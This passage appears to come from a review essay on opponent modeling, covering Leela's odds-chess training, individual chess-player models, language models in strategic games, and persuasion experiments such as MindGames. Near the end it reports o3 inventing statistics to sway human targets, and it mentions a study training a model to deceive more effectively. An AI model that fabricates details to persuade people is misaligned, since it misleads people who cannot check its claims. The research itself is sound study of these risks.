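Suppose a quiet move gives the engine a 10% chance of winning whatever the reply. A trap gives it a 2% chance if the opponent finds the one correct reply and 60% otherwise. An engine that assumes perfect replies plays the quiet move. But if people find the correct reply 70% of the time, the trap gives a 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 60 = 19.4% chance of winning, almost twice as high. The trap is better unless people find the reply more than 86% of the time. As in poker, the extra gain carries a risk, because an opponent who is stronger than the model predicts may find the correct reply and leave the engine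 with a 2% chance instead of 10%.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program that learned chess mostly by playing against itself. Its developers have changed its assumptions about opponents in three ways.

The first was a setting called contempt, introduced in 2023. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the user enters the difference between the two players' ratings. A rating measures playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above another should score about 75% against them. Contempt models the opponent with a single number, much like the average level in a cognitive hierarchy. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that Leela seeks sharper positions when the gap is larger.

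The second change was to train Leela on games in which it started without a knight and faced a program that imitated strong human play, as Marcogio9 (2024) describes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. In Larry Kaufman's discussion thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025), developers say they generate between 100,000 and 500,000 such games for each new network, and that the two sides never swap colors. The network therefore learns how to play a piece down with one color and what humanlike opponents do with the other. This helps it find moves whose refutations people tend to miss.

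*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes the resulting style. Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when this worsens its position, and it heads for unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with. A player as strong as Leela would punish many of these moves.

### More thinking, worse play

The third change concerned search, the process by which Leela explores possible continuations before it moves. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search increasingly focuses on the replies that turn out best for the opponent. With enough searching, the program again assumes a nearly perfect opponent and rejects moves that set traps.

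Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by freezing the odds of each opponent reply early in the search. For example, if the limit is ten visits and six have gone to one natural reply, the search gives that reply a 60% chance from then on, even if it turns out to be bad. Leela's own moves are still chosen using the full search. Joshi compared the two methods in games that Leela started without its queen.

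| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in odds chess. The handicap and the opponent stayed the same, and at each search depth only the assumption about the opponent changed. Searching 25 times as many positions made Leela play worse under the ordinary assumption, but more computation helped it a lot when the search assumed a weak opponent. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

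As in the guessing games, deeper reasoning made results worse when the model of the opponent was wrong. The result also shows how much a program gains from combining a fairly accurate model of weak play with a strong search for ways to use it.

### Results against grandmasters

Before these changes, Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, had the best results at knight odds with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. With its new training, Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 at the same time limit in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

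| Program at knight odds | Opponent | Program's wins, draws and losses | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon | Three grandmasters | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| Leela with contempt only | David Navara | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Leela after special training | Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Leela after special training | Awonder Liang | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |

*A draw counts as half a win.*

If the opponents had been equally strong, the difference between Komodo Dragon and Leela against Lenderman would amount to 400 rating points. But besides the opponent model, the two programs' networks and search methods also differed, and Komodo Dragon's developers handicapped it further. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on both projects, writes in *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn* (2021) that it used only about half its time against Anthony Wirig. That match also counted draws as wins for the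 program, which gave it an unusual reason to seek a draw and Wirig an unusual reason to avoid one. Against Ben Finegold, the program played with a fifth of his time limit.

Comparing two of Leela's own matches is more informative. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports matches against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings, Navara in March 2024 and Liang in December 2024. Leela did better in the second match, and the developers credit the specialized network. Joshi's search method can't explain the improvement because it came later. Still, these are single matches against different people, each played at a mixture of time limits.

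Hikaru Nakamura, an even stronger player and one of the world's best, lost 14–2 to Leela in fast games (three minutes per player plus two seconds per move) when it started without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

### Time and practice protect people

People did much better when they had time to think. In a match with an hour per player, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated below Navara and Liang, led Leela 4–3 at knight odds with one game to go, according to a post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

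Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) measures the effect more carefully, at rook odds. With 90 minutes per player, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of about 2320. In three-minute games against leading grandmasters, its results corresponded to about 2910. The gap of almost 600 points is somewhat larger than the usual 500 or so between slow and fast chess. Leela played quickly in both settings, so the difference came mainly from its human opponents. They lost mostly by overlooking something in complicated positions, rather than through obvious blunders. Nobody won a game with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess.

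Practice helped too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. With three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won by 20 to 14, despite losing on his first day. He said that he had benefited from many earlier games in which Leela played without a queen.

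The program had no network trained for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds, so its model of human weaknesses carried over to a new starting position. But it didn't adapt to Xiong as he learned how it played. A fixed model of how people play becomes less useful when they can study the program that uses it.

Developers also have only rough ways of testing such a model before using it against people. In *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match* (2022), Kaufman mentions a search method that did worse than Komodo's standard one against simulated humans but better against real people in games of moderate length. He suspects real people examine far fewer continuations than the simulated ones.

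### Does an individual model help?

Leela's opponent model and the learner model of Dezfouli and colleagues both describe people in general. Chess is well suited to studying what a model of one person would add, because some players have tens of thousands of recorded games.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine networks that predict the moves of chess players at different ratings. Maia trained on millions of games between people. Each network best predicted players near the rating it had trained on, and all of them predicted human moves much better than Leela or Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. Stockfish's strongest version predicted even fairly weak players better than its weakened versions did.

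Predicting people's moves is a different skill from beating them, since Maia is far better than Stockfish at the first and far worse at the second. In an even game, a strong engine has little need for a model of how people play. Such a model matters in odds games, where the engine has to induce mistakes, but even there the developers had to combine it with a strong player.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues then adapted Maia to 400 individual players in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022). The table shows how often each player's individual model predicted their exact move after the opening, compared with the population model closest to their rating.

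| Games available from the player | Population model | Individual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The average gain in accuracy was 4 to 5 percentage points, or about two more correct predictions over 40 moves. With only 1,000 games, the individual model was worse than the population model, probably because it fit random noise in the data.

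Later methods need less data from each player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of about 1.9 points from only 20 games, by first matching a new player to well-documented ones. Like the Bayesian poker programs, it uses a better population model to make up for scarce individual data. Famous players seem harder to model individually. When Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette adapted a newer version of Maia to 16 champions in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

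Even a small gain in accuracy can reflect a lot of information about a person. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the individual models identified the player 98% of the time. Given only the moves that were serious mistakes, they did so 99% of the time. People apparently blunder in characteristic ways, which an opponent would want to know.

Average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model can be used to exploit a player. A program doesn't need to predict every move if it can recognize the few positions in which this player will probably make a mistake. Population models are weak at this. *Otter* (2026), which also takes account of a player's history and remaining time, systematically underpredicts blunders because it learns to expect the most common move. Its developers describe this as a limitation of all earlier human chess models. Individual models also predicted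 good moves better than bad ones, but they were more accurate than the population models on both.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that someone could practice against a model of a particular opponent to raise their chance of beating that opponent. They also say that knowing an opponent's next move is less useful than knowing the best move to play. Neither they nor the later studies of individual models tested whether such practice helps people win.

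A direct test would be simple to design. Leela could give the same people odds, using a population model in some games and a model of each player in others, with the same search and time limit. Until someone runs this test, the evidence that individual models help exploitation comes from poker programs playing other programs. We can't yet tell from chess whether such models also help against people, let alone whether personal data makes AI persuasion stronger.

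### From games to conversation

Like the poker programs, all these programs had a fixed list of moves, exact rewards and far more practice than real people could have given them. The adversary in the first task had only four options in each round, since it could reward either square, both or neither.

Success is also harder to measure in conversation. A program can tell at once whether someone picked the target square, but a listener may say she agrees without having changed her mind, or may change it a week later. A system that learned from expressed agreement could become good at getting people to say they agree without getting much better at changing their minds.

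A language model could in principle simulate the listener, as the recurrent network simulated human players. But the adversary would then select arguments that work on the simulation, and the drop from 76% to 70% in a task with two squares suggests that some of them would fail on people. The drop could be much larger in conversation, where the simulation can be wrong in far more ways.

The experiments apply more directly to apps and websites that decide what to show or reward next. These systems have many users who repeatedly choose among a few options, and they have an immediate measure of success, such as a click. Their designers could use Dezfouli and colleagues' method almost unchanged.

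## How well do language models model the players they face?

A language model can play many games and also hold a conversation, so its skill at modeling opponents bears more directly on manipulation than that of Leela, which can only play chess, or Pluribus, which can only play poker. Researchers have mostly tested this skill with games, and their tests often mix up three abilities: describing an opponent, predicting the opponent's next move, and using that prediction to do better in the game.

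Suppose a language model plays poker against Anna. It describes her if it writes that she gives up too easily, and it predicts her if it puts the chance that she will fold to the next bet at 70%. Even with a perfect description, it could still lose, because it profits only if it bluffs her often enough to win more than equilibrium play would.

### Do language models expect too much of people?

In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, a low guess suggests many steps of reasoning. Kader and Lee had six models play it 100 times each in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). Three were standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5), and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer (o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking and Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0). The reasoning models went at least one to two steps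 further on average. o1-preview went furthest, and both it and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking took many more steps than people usually do. All six models could work out the best guess when told what the others would pick, so trouble with arithmetic doesn't explain why the standard models took fewer steps.

Reasoning more deeply than people do isn't an advantage when playing against them. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play this game: Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (The Daily Star, *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*). According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models overestimated the rationality of both first-year students and experienced scientists, and often lost by playing too cleverly. They guessed about 18 where people guessed 37 (Teo, 2026, *LLM Agents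 as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*).

If people guess 37 on average, the winning guess is about 25. The models' guess of 18 is off by 7, which is closer than the average person's guess, which is off by 12, but the models would still lose to anyone who guessed 22.

A model that guesses low may overestimate people's reasoning, or it may just be repeating the textbook answer, 0. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* provides more direct evidence. It compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus and other models with a large dataset of human decisions. The predictions were closer to a classic model of rational choice than to what people did, so these models, at least, had an inaccurate population model.

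People's strategies also outperformed those of language models at Colonel Blotto, according to *Not Yet* (2026). In this game, two players each divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield. No division is best against every opponent, so players have to anticipate each other. People hardly changed their strategies when language models joined the tournament, unlike the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study, who guessed lower when playing against language models.

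### Inferring a level from moves

Researchers estimate a player's level by calculating what a player at each level would do, then finding the level, or mixture of levels, that makes the observed moves most likely. This works only if players at different levels would make different moves.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) points out that a negotiation game from an earlier study of language models fails this condition. Suppose two players each claim some of ten coins and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about others, claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four. A level-2 player expects a claim of four and so claims six, the same as the level-0 player.

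The solutions to well-known games also probably appear in the models' training data. Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed four games in which players at each level, up to at least level 9, make a different move. They also changed the numbers in a familiar game so that the published answer no longer works. In that game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who requests 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on.

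One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the model was told how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, it could see only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random errors.

| Game | Correct when told the opponent's level | Correct from 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
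| Simultaneous demands for a shared sum | 49–88% | Under 3% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

*Range across the four models. The second column of results is for the opponents who made the fewest errors.*

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when it was given the level. It usually got each step right but miscounted the steps and stopped one level short. The other models did well in this condition, so their poor results in the auction and the demand game came from having to work out the level themselves. In the auction they were mostly off by only one level, but in the demand game they rarely came that close.

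Sometimes the models described the opponent correctly and still chose the wrong move. They identified a level-0 opponent in their written reasoning but then reasoned several steps too far. They also identified the deepest-reasoning opponent almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials against it they asked for 70, as a level-0 player would, when the best request was 50.

### Adapting to the opponent

A player that models its opponents well should adapt its play to them. Liu and colleagues found that the average reasoning levels of six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, hardly changed with the opponent. All six reasoned at a higher level when they had a record of earlier rounds.

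Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a ten-round game in which four players contribute tokens to a shared pot. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People contribute less over the rounds as they see what others do. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models didn't hold back in the last round even when the instructions pointed out that it was the last.

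GPT-5 adapted much better. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had it play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. They replaced the names of the moves with letters because language models tend to favor certain moves in the usual version. GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against all three programs. It did better as the programs reasoned more deeply, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse. A statistical model of its choices suggested that it mostly played one level above each program. People clearly did so only against the level-0 program.

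The copies of GPT-5 that adapted correctly more often did not reliably score higher. The correlation was 0.12 on one measure and −0.07 on another, and neither was statistically significant. The copies may have played too much alike for a correlation to show up. The estimates are also rough because, in almost half of all rounds, the statistical model couldn't clearly determine what level a player expected.

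Sohail and colleagues' other game separates prediction from profit more clearly. The language model plays an employee who can work or shirk, and a program plays an employer who can choose whether to inspect. The employer adapts to the employee's habits over 150 rounds. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

| Model | Points per round, no prediction | Points per round, with prediction | Accuracy of predictions |
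|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

Gemini's predictions were less accurate than coin flips, but making them raised its earnings by more than half, probably because the models had been repeating the same moves. DeepSeek, for example, had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which the employer could easily anticipate. Having to make a prediction led the models to vary their moves, and groups that switched more often tended to earn more. GPT-5 earned 26.6 points without being asked for predictions, about as much as people did.

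Earnings can also mislead because some games favor one side. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a player who correctly predicts a random opponent raises her average payoff from −0.17 to 0.5, but the opponent gets 3. To tell whether she exploited him, we have to compare her payoff with what she would have earned from equilibrium play, not with his payoff.

### Inferring what someone wants from their offers

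Knowing what a person wants is often more useful to a manipulator than knowing how many steps ahead she thinks. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight models could infer a negotiator's preferences from its offers in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1.

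The negotiators were programs that bargained over several issues at once, such as the destination and accommodation for a holiday. Each valued a possible deal $o$ at

$$U(o) = \sum_i W_i V_i(o)$$

where $W_i$ is the importance of issue $i$ and $V_i(o)$ is how much the negotiator likes what the deal offers on that issue. The language models saw up to 20 rounds of offers and estimated all of these numbers. The researchers then ranked every possible deal by its estimated value and by its true value, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings were identical.

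The models were compared with a simple counting rule from competitions between negotiating programs held in 2013 or earlier. The rule assumes that an issue matters more to a negotiator who keeps the same demand on it, and that an option is more attractive to the negotiator if it comes up often.

| Negotiation | Eight language models | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.71–0.80 | 0.71 |
| Fruit | 0.70–0.83 | 0.77 |
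| Energy | 0.56–0.76 | 0.74 |
| Holiday | 0.70–0.80 | 0.76 |
| Island | 0.58–0.85 | 0.90 |

Averaged over the five negotiations, the counting rule scored 0.78 and the language models scored between 0.67 and 0.76, though Kuru and colleagues stress that language models often beat the traditional methods. Some models were better than the counting rule at estimating the exact value of a deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the counting rule.

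The models also got a lot of help from their instructions, which explained that early offers reflect what a negotiator really wants and that issues it rarely changes matter more. The counting rule assumes much the same. The negotiators were programs that made concessions in fairly regular ways, whereas a person might bluff about her priorities. And because the language models only watched, the experiment doesn't show whether their estimates would have won them better deals.

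### Taking notes at the poker table

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) tested whether language models would build models of their opponents during play. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands of Texas hold'em against each other. In half of the 20 sessions, the copies could keep notes from one hand to the next. They also received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

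The notes quickly became more sophisticated. In the first few hands, the copies gave each other labels such as "aggressive player." By hands 8 to 15, they were writing conditional predictions, for instance that a player who bets and then checks is probably weak. Soon afterwards, many were writing about how the others saw them and planning bluffs that relied on their reputation for caution.

The copies also acted on their notes. One recorded that an opponent called Doyle folded under pressure at a certain stage, then raised three times with a poor hand until he folded. The copies bluffed based on a belief about a particular opponent in 18% of hands when they had both notes and strategy advice, and in 12% when they had only notes. Without notes, they never did so, although they still made ordinary bluffs in 14 to 20% of hands.

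This contrast is less impressive than it looks because Lin and Hou judged how well a copy modeled its opponents by reading its notes, so copies that couldn't keep notes had little chance of scoring above zero. The modeling also wasn't entirely spontaneous, since the instructions told copies without strategy advice to track their opponents.

The notes were also not very accurate. Of 56 labels, 55.4% correctly described how the opponent differed from the other players, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The notes still contained some information, because the copies used stronger language about opponents whose play was more unusual (a correlation of 0.36). The players may not have differed much, since all three were the same model.

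It is also unclear whether the notes helped anyone win chips. With notes and advice, the richest player finished an average of 45,246 chips ahead of the poorest, compared with 22,535 with advice alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first figure is more than the 30,000 chips the three players started with between them, so either they could buy more or something is wrong with the count. A wider gap wouldn't show that notes help anyway, because everyone at the table had them and one copy's gain was another's loss. A better test would seat copies with notes against copies without them.

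In this experiment, language models described their opponents fluently and bluffed based on those descriptions, but there was no good evidence that the descriptions were accurate or that the bluffs helped.

### Poker against a near-perfect opponent

More is known about how well language models play poker in general. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against the same program, and also tested them with rules written by expert players and selected to fit each decision.

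| Model | Loss without expert rules | Loss with expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 | not tested |

*Thousandths of a big blind lost per hand, after a correction for luck. Many of the estimates are uncertain by 20 to 60 points or more.*

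Every model lost, but progress has been fast. GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who always folds, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much as GPT-4. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were available by May 2026, so later models may well do better.

Strong professionals win about 50 per hand against other people, but even top specialists lost 147 per hand to Libratus. The comparison is loose because the programs differ, but a model that loses 132 per hand to a near-perfect opponent isn't necessarily weak by human standards.

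These results contain almost no information about opponent modeling, because each hand started afresh and GTO Wizard AI has hardly any weaknesses to discover. As Provost and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures how many costly mistakes a model makes. Some of these mistakes were very basic. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its own two cards were of the same suit. The expert rules contained nothing about the particular opponent, yet they roughly halved the losses of all three models that received them.

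The models may be more exploitable than their losses suggest. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have folded to every reraise. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it didn't take advantage of this.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of older models with the way professionals think. Even o4-mini, the best of them, relied partly on rules of thumb and got facts wrong, such as how strong a hand was. The paper also found that models sometimes acted against their own reasoning. In one case, a small Qwen model raised with a weak hand after correctly concluding that it should fold.

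Dai and colleagues tested eight language models at Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. All eight lost to a program that plays the equilibrium strategy, but several beat weaker programs. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, won 60.5 chips from one such program in 100 games. The researchers take this as a sign that large models can exploit opponents who stray from equilibrium. But equilibrium play can beat such opponents too, and they didn't test whether the language models won more than an equilibrium player would have.

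### Winning at Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions, run Game Arena, a public platform where language models compete at games. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the platform was adding poker and Werewolf to its chess contest. The top eight models played a tournament of two-player no-limit hold'em.

Winning a poker tournament against other language models is good evidence that a model plays poker better than they do, but it doesn't show whether the winner modeled its opponents. Kelly writes that poker requires models to infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their styles, but a model could also win by making fewer mistakes than the others, as Libratus did against professionals. To test for opponent modeling, the organizers could hide the record of earlier hands from the model and see whether it wins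 less, as Murgoci and colleagues did with AlphaExploitem.

Werewolf comes closer to manipulation. A few players are secretly werewolves and have to lie convincingly, while the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in early 2026. According to Kelly, they noticed when a player's votes contradicted the player's statements, and used this to persuade their teammates.

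This is better evidence of modeling than a poker win, because players have little information except what the others say and do. But a model can also win because its teammates play well, because it speaks persuasively without understanding its listeners, or because its opponents are gullible. The opponents are also language models, and an argument that convinces them might not convince a person. The organizers could measure modeling separately by asking each model before a vote how it expects every other player to vote, then checking whether the best predictors also win the most games.

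## Do language models persuade and deceive by modeling the other mind?

Two studies from 2026 are more direct tests than Werewolf of whether language models persuade and deceive by understanding their targets, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a language model failed at a persuasion task that required it to find out what its target knew and wanted, yet it persuaded people at least as well as other people did. In the other, training a language model to judge what its target already knew made it about three times as successful at deceiving that target.

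### A game that punishes saying too much

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes three experiments with a game called MindGames. A persuader chats with a target, who then chooses one of three policy proposals. The persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, making nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target knows five.

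In one game built on these rules, the proposals concern AI policy, and the target likes safety, development speed and public trust. A proposal gains 1 point for each of these that it raises and loses 1 for each that it lowers.

| Proposal | What the target knows | What only the persuader knows | Score at first | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on safety or trust | Raises speed | 0 | 1 |
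| B | No effect on safety | Raises speed and trust | 0 | 2 |
| C | Raises speed, no effect on trust | Lowers safety | 1 | 0 |

The persuader wants the target to choose A, but the target starts out preferring C. Revealing that A raises speed only ties A with C, and the target may still stay with C. If the persuader also reveals that C lowers safety, A scores highest. But a persuader who then praises B's effects on speed and trust loses, because B then scores 2, more than A.

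The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others. The choice of facts depends on what the target knows and likes, so the persuader needs a model of the target. To win, the persuader must also steer the target away from the proposal it would choose if it knew everything. The persuader can do this by leaving facts out, without saying anything false.

Talking at random rarely works. The researchers count two of the nine facts as necessary, two as fatal and five as irrelevant. A persuader who makes $n$ random disclosures, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

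$$P(n) = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the bracket is the chance of then disclosing both necessary ones. Even with six disclosures, the best number, the persuader wins only 7.5% of the time.

The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half of the games, and had to ask or guess in the other half.

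### A target that rhetoric can't move

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It accepted every fact it was given as true and answered truthfully when asked about its information or preferences, but it never volunteered anything. Flattery, emotion and clever framing had no effect on it. When two proposals tied, it kept the one it had preferred earlier.

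The persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The researchers compared it with 124 people who had played the same game in the 2025 study by Moore and colleagues. When the bot's knowledge and values were shown, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When this information was hidden, o3 won only 6%, which is no better than chance, and people won 29%.

When the information was hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the bot's knowledge or values and revealed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It repeated the argument twice before asking how the bot felt about either effect. The bot disliked both, and o3 had already told it most of the facts it should have withheld.

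The researchers conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind, the ability to plan persuasion with a causal model of the target's mind. They suggest that o3 matches arguments to situations by association. But they acknowledge that it may instead have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it had already revealed. Its training on cooperative conversation may also have prepared it badly for a partner who volunteers nothing. Errors in sorting the messages probably mattered less, because GPT-4o, which sorted them into questions and disclosures for the bot, agreed with a human rater on about 90% of a small sample.

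An earlier result suggests that the main difficulty is getting the information. Moore and colleagues had seen the same failure in o1-preview and tested several changes, each over 20 games. Hinting that the model might ask about the target's preferences didn't help. Showing it an example of a well-played game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%. When it had to choose from a fixed menu each turn, either to ask something or to reveal something, it won 80% of the time, about as often as when it could see the target's values from the start.

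So o1-preview could plan around a target's mind once it had the facts, and it could get the facts when the format pushed it to, but it didn't tend to seek them before arguing. That weakness is easier to fix than an inability to represent other minds. Weaker models without extended reasoning asked more questions after the changes but won no more often.

People had the opposite difficulty, since seeing the bot's values didn't help them. They kept asking questions whose answers were on the screen, and many apparently couldn't work out which facts to reveal. Some people won every game and others won none.

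### People are easier to persuade

The researchers then replaced the bot with people. In one experiment, with 152 people, the targets role-played assigned values, such as liking safety and disliking speed, and earned $1 whenever they chose the proposal that best fit those values. In another, with 79 people, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

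| Target | o3, information hidden | o3, information shown | People, information hidden | People, information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

*Share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.*

Against human targets, o3's disadvantage disappeared. When the information was hidden, it did somewhat better than human persuaders, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. Its lead was larger when the information was shown. That lead was clear with assigned values and borderline with people's own values, after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

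These percentages come from few games. The researchers kept only those in which the target's choice before the conversation fitted the target's values. This removed 182 of 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of 370 with people's own values. The second experiment left o3 with 23 games with hidden information and 18 with shown information, so its 94% means 17 wins out of 18.

The small samples create the most uncertainty about whether o3 used information about individuals. When targets were assigned values, seeing their mental states raised o3's success rate from 51% to 66%, which could be chance. When targets used their own values, the rate rose from 43% to 94%, a statistically significant increase that multiplied the odds of success by about 22. With the discarded games included, the odds less than double and the effect is no longer significant. Neither analysis is ideal, because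 some of the discarded targets may have favored the persuader's proposal before the conversation began. Information about individuals may well have helped o3 persuade people, but these experiments don't show how much.

There is stronger evidence that o3 succeeded without looking for such information. When assigned values were hidden, it asked only 0.4 questions per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders, and still won half the time. Arguing first and asking questions later, if at all, had failed against the bot but worked on people.

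### Why the same arguments worked on people

Part of the explanation is that people volunteer information. If a target asks which option would do most for the environment, the persuader learns what she cares about and can skip asking, which o3 was bad at.

But o3 didn't make the best use of what people told it. After each conversation, the researchers worked out what the rational bot would have chosen given the same information. In the games with hidden assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. If o3 had been using people's hints to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too. Human persuaders showed the same gap, succeeding 34% of the time with people and 2% with the simulated bot. They could plan around another mind when persuading the bot required it, but mostly didn't when the target was a person.

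Some of the gap may exist because people obliged the persuader when switching made them no worse off, whereas the bot kept its earlier choice. In a fifth of the games with assigned values, the target's final choice differed from the bot's but was equally good given what the target had heard. In another 19%, the person chose something better than the bot would have, and the bot never did better than the person. The persuaders didn't talk these targets into choices that were bad by their assigned values, so the experiment is better evidence of persuasion than of harmful manipulation.

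The researchers also suspect that o3 persuaded people by saying more. Its messages were almost three times as long as those of human persuaders, and it revealed more than twice as many facts. But their analysis gives this idea little support. In the games with assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of facts made no clear difference. o3 still had a significant advantage over people after the researchers controlled for both. However, because nearly all the long messages came from o3, a statistical model can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effects of o3's other qualities.

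Another possible explanation, based on the transcripts, is that o3 made things up. In a game about school lunches, the target preferred a proposal that increased student choice. o3 replied that extra options raise food waste by 15 to 20% and lead children to pick less healthy meals, and the target gave in. In a game about ocean energy, o3 said that 2% of the project's revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal raised, lowered or didn't affect each of three things, so o3 had no basis for these details. The bot ignored them, but people couldn't check them, and they made o3's case sound well informed.

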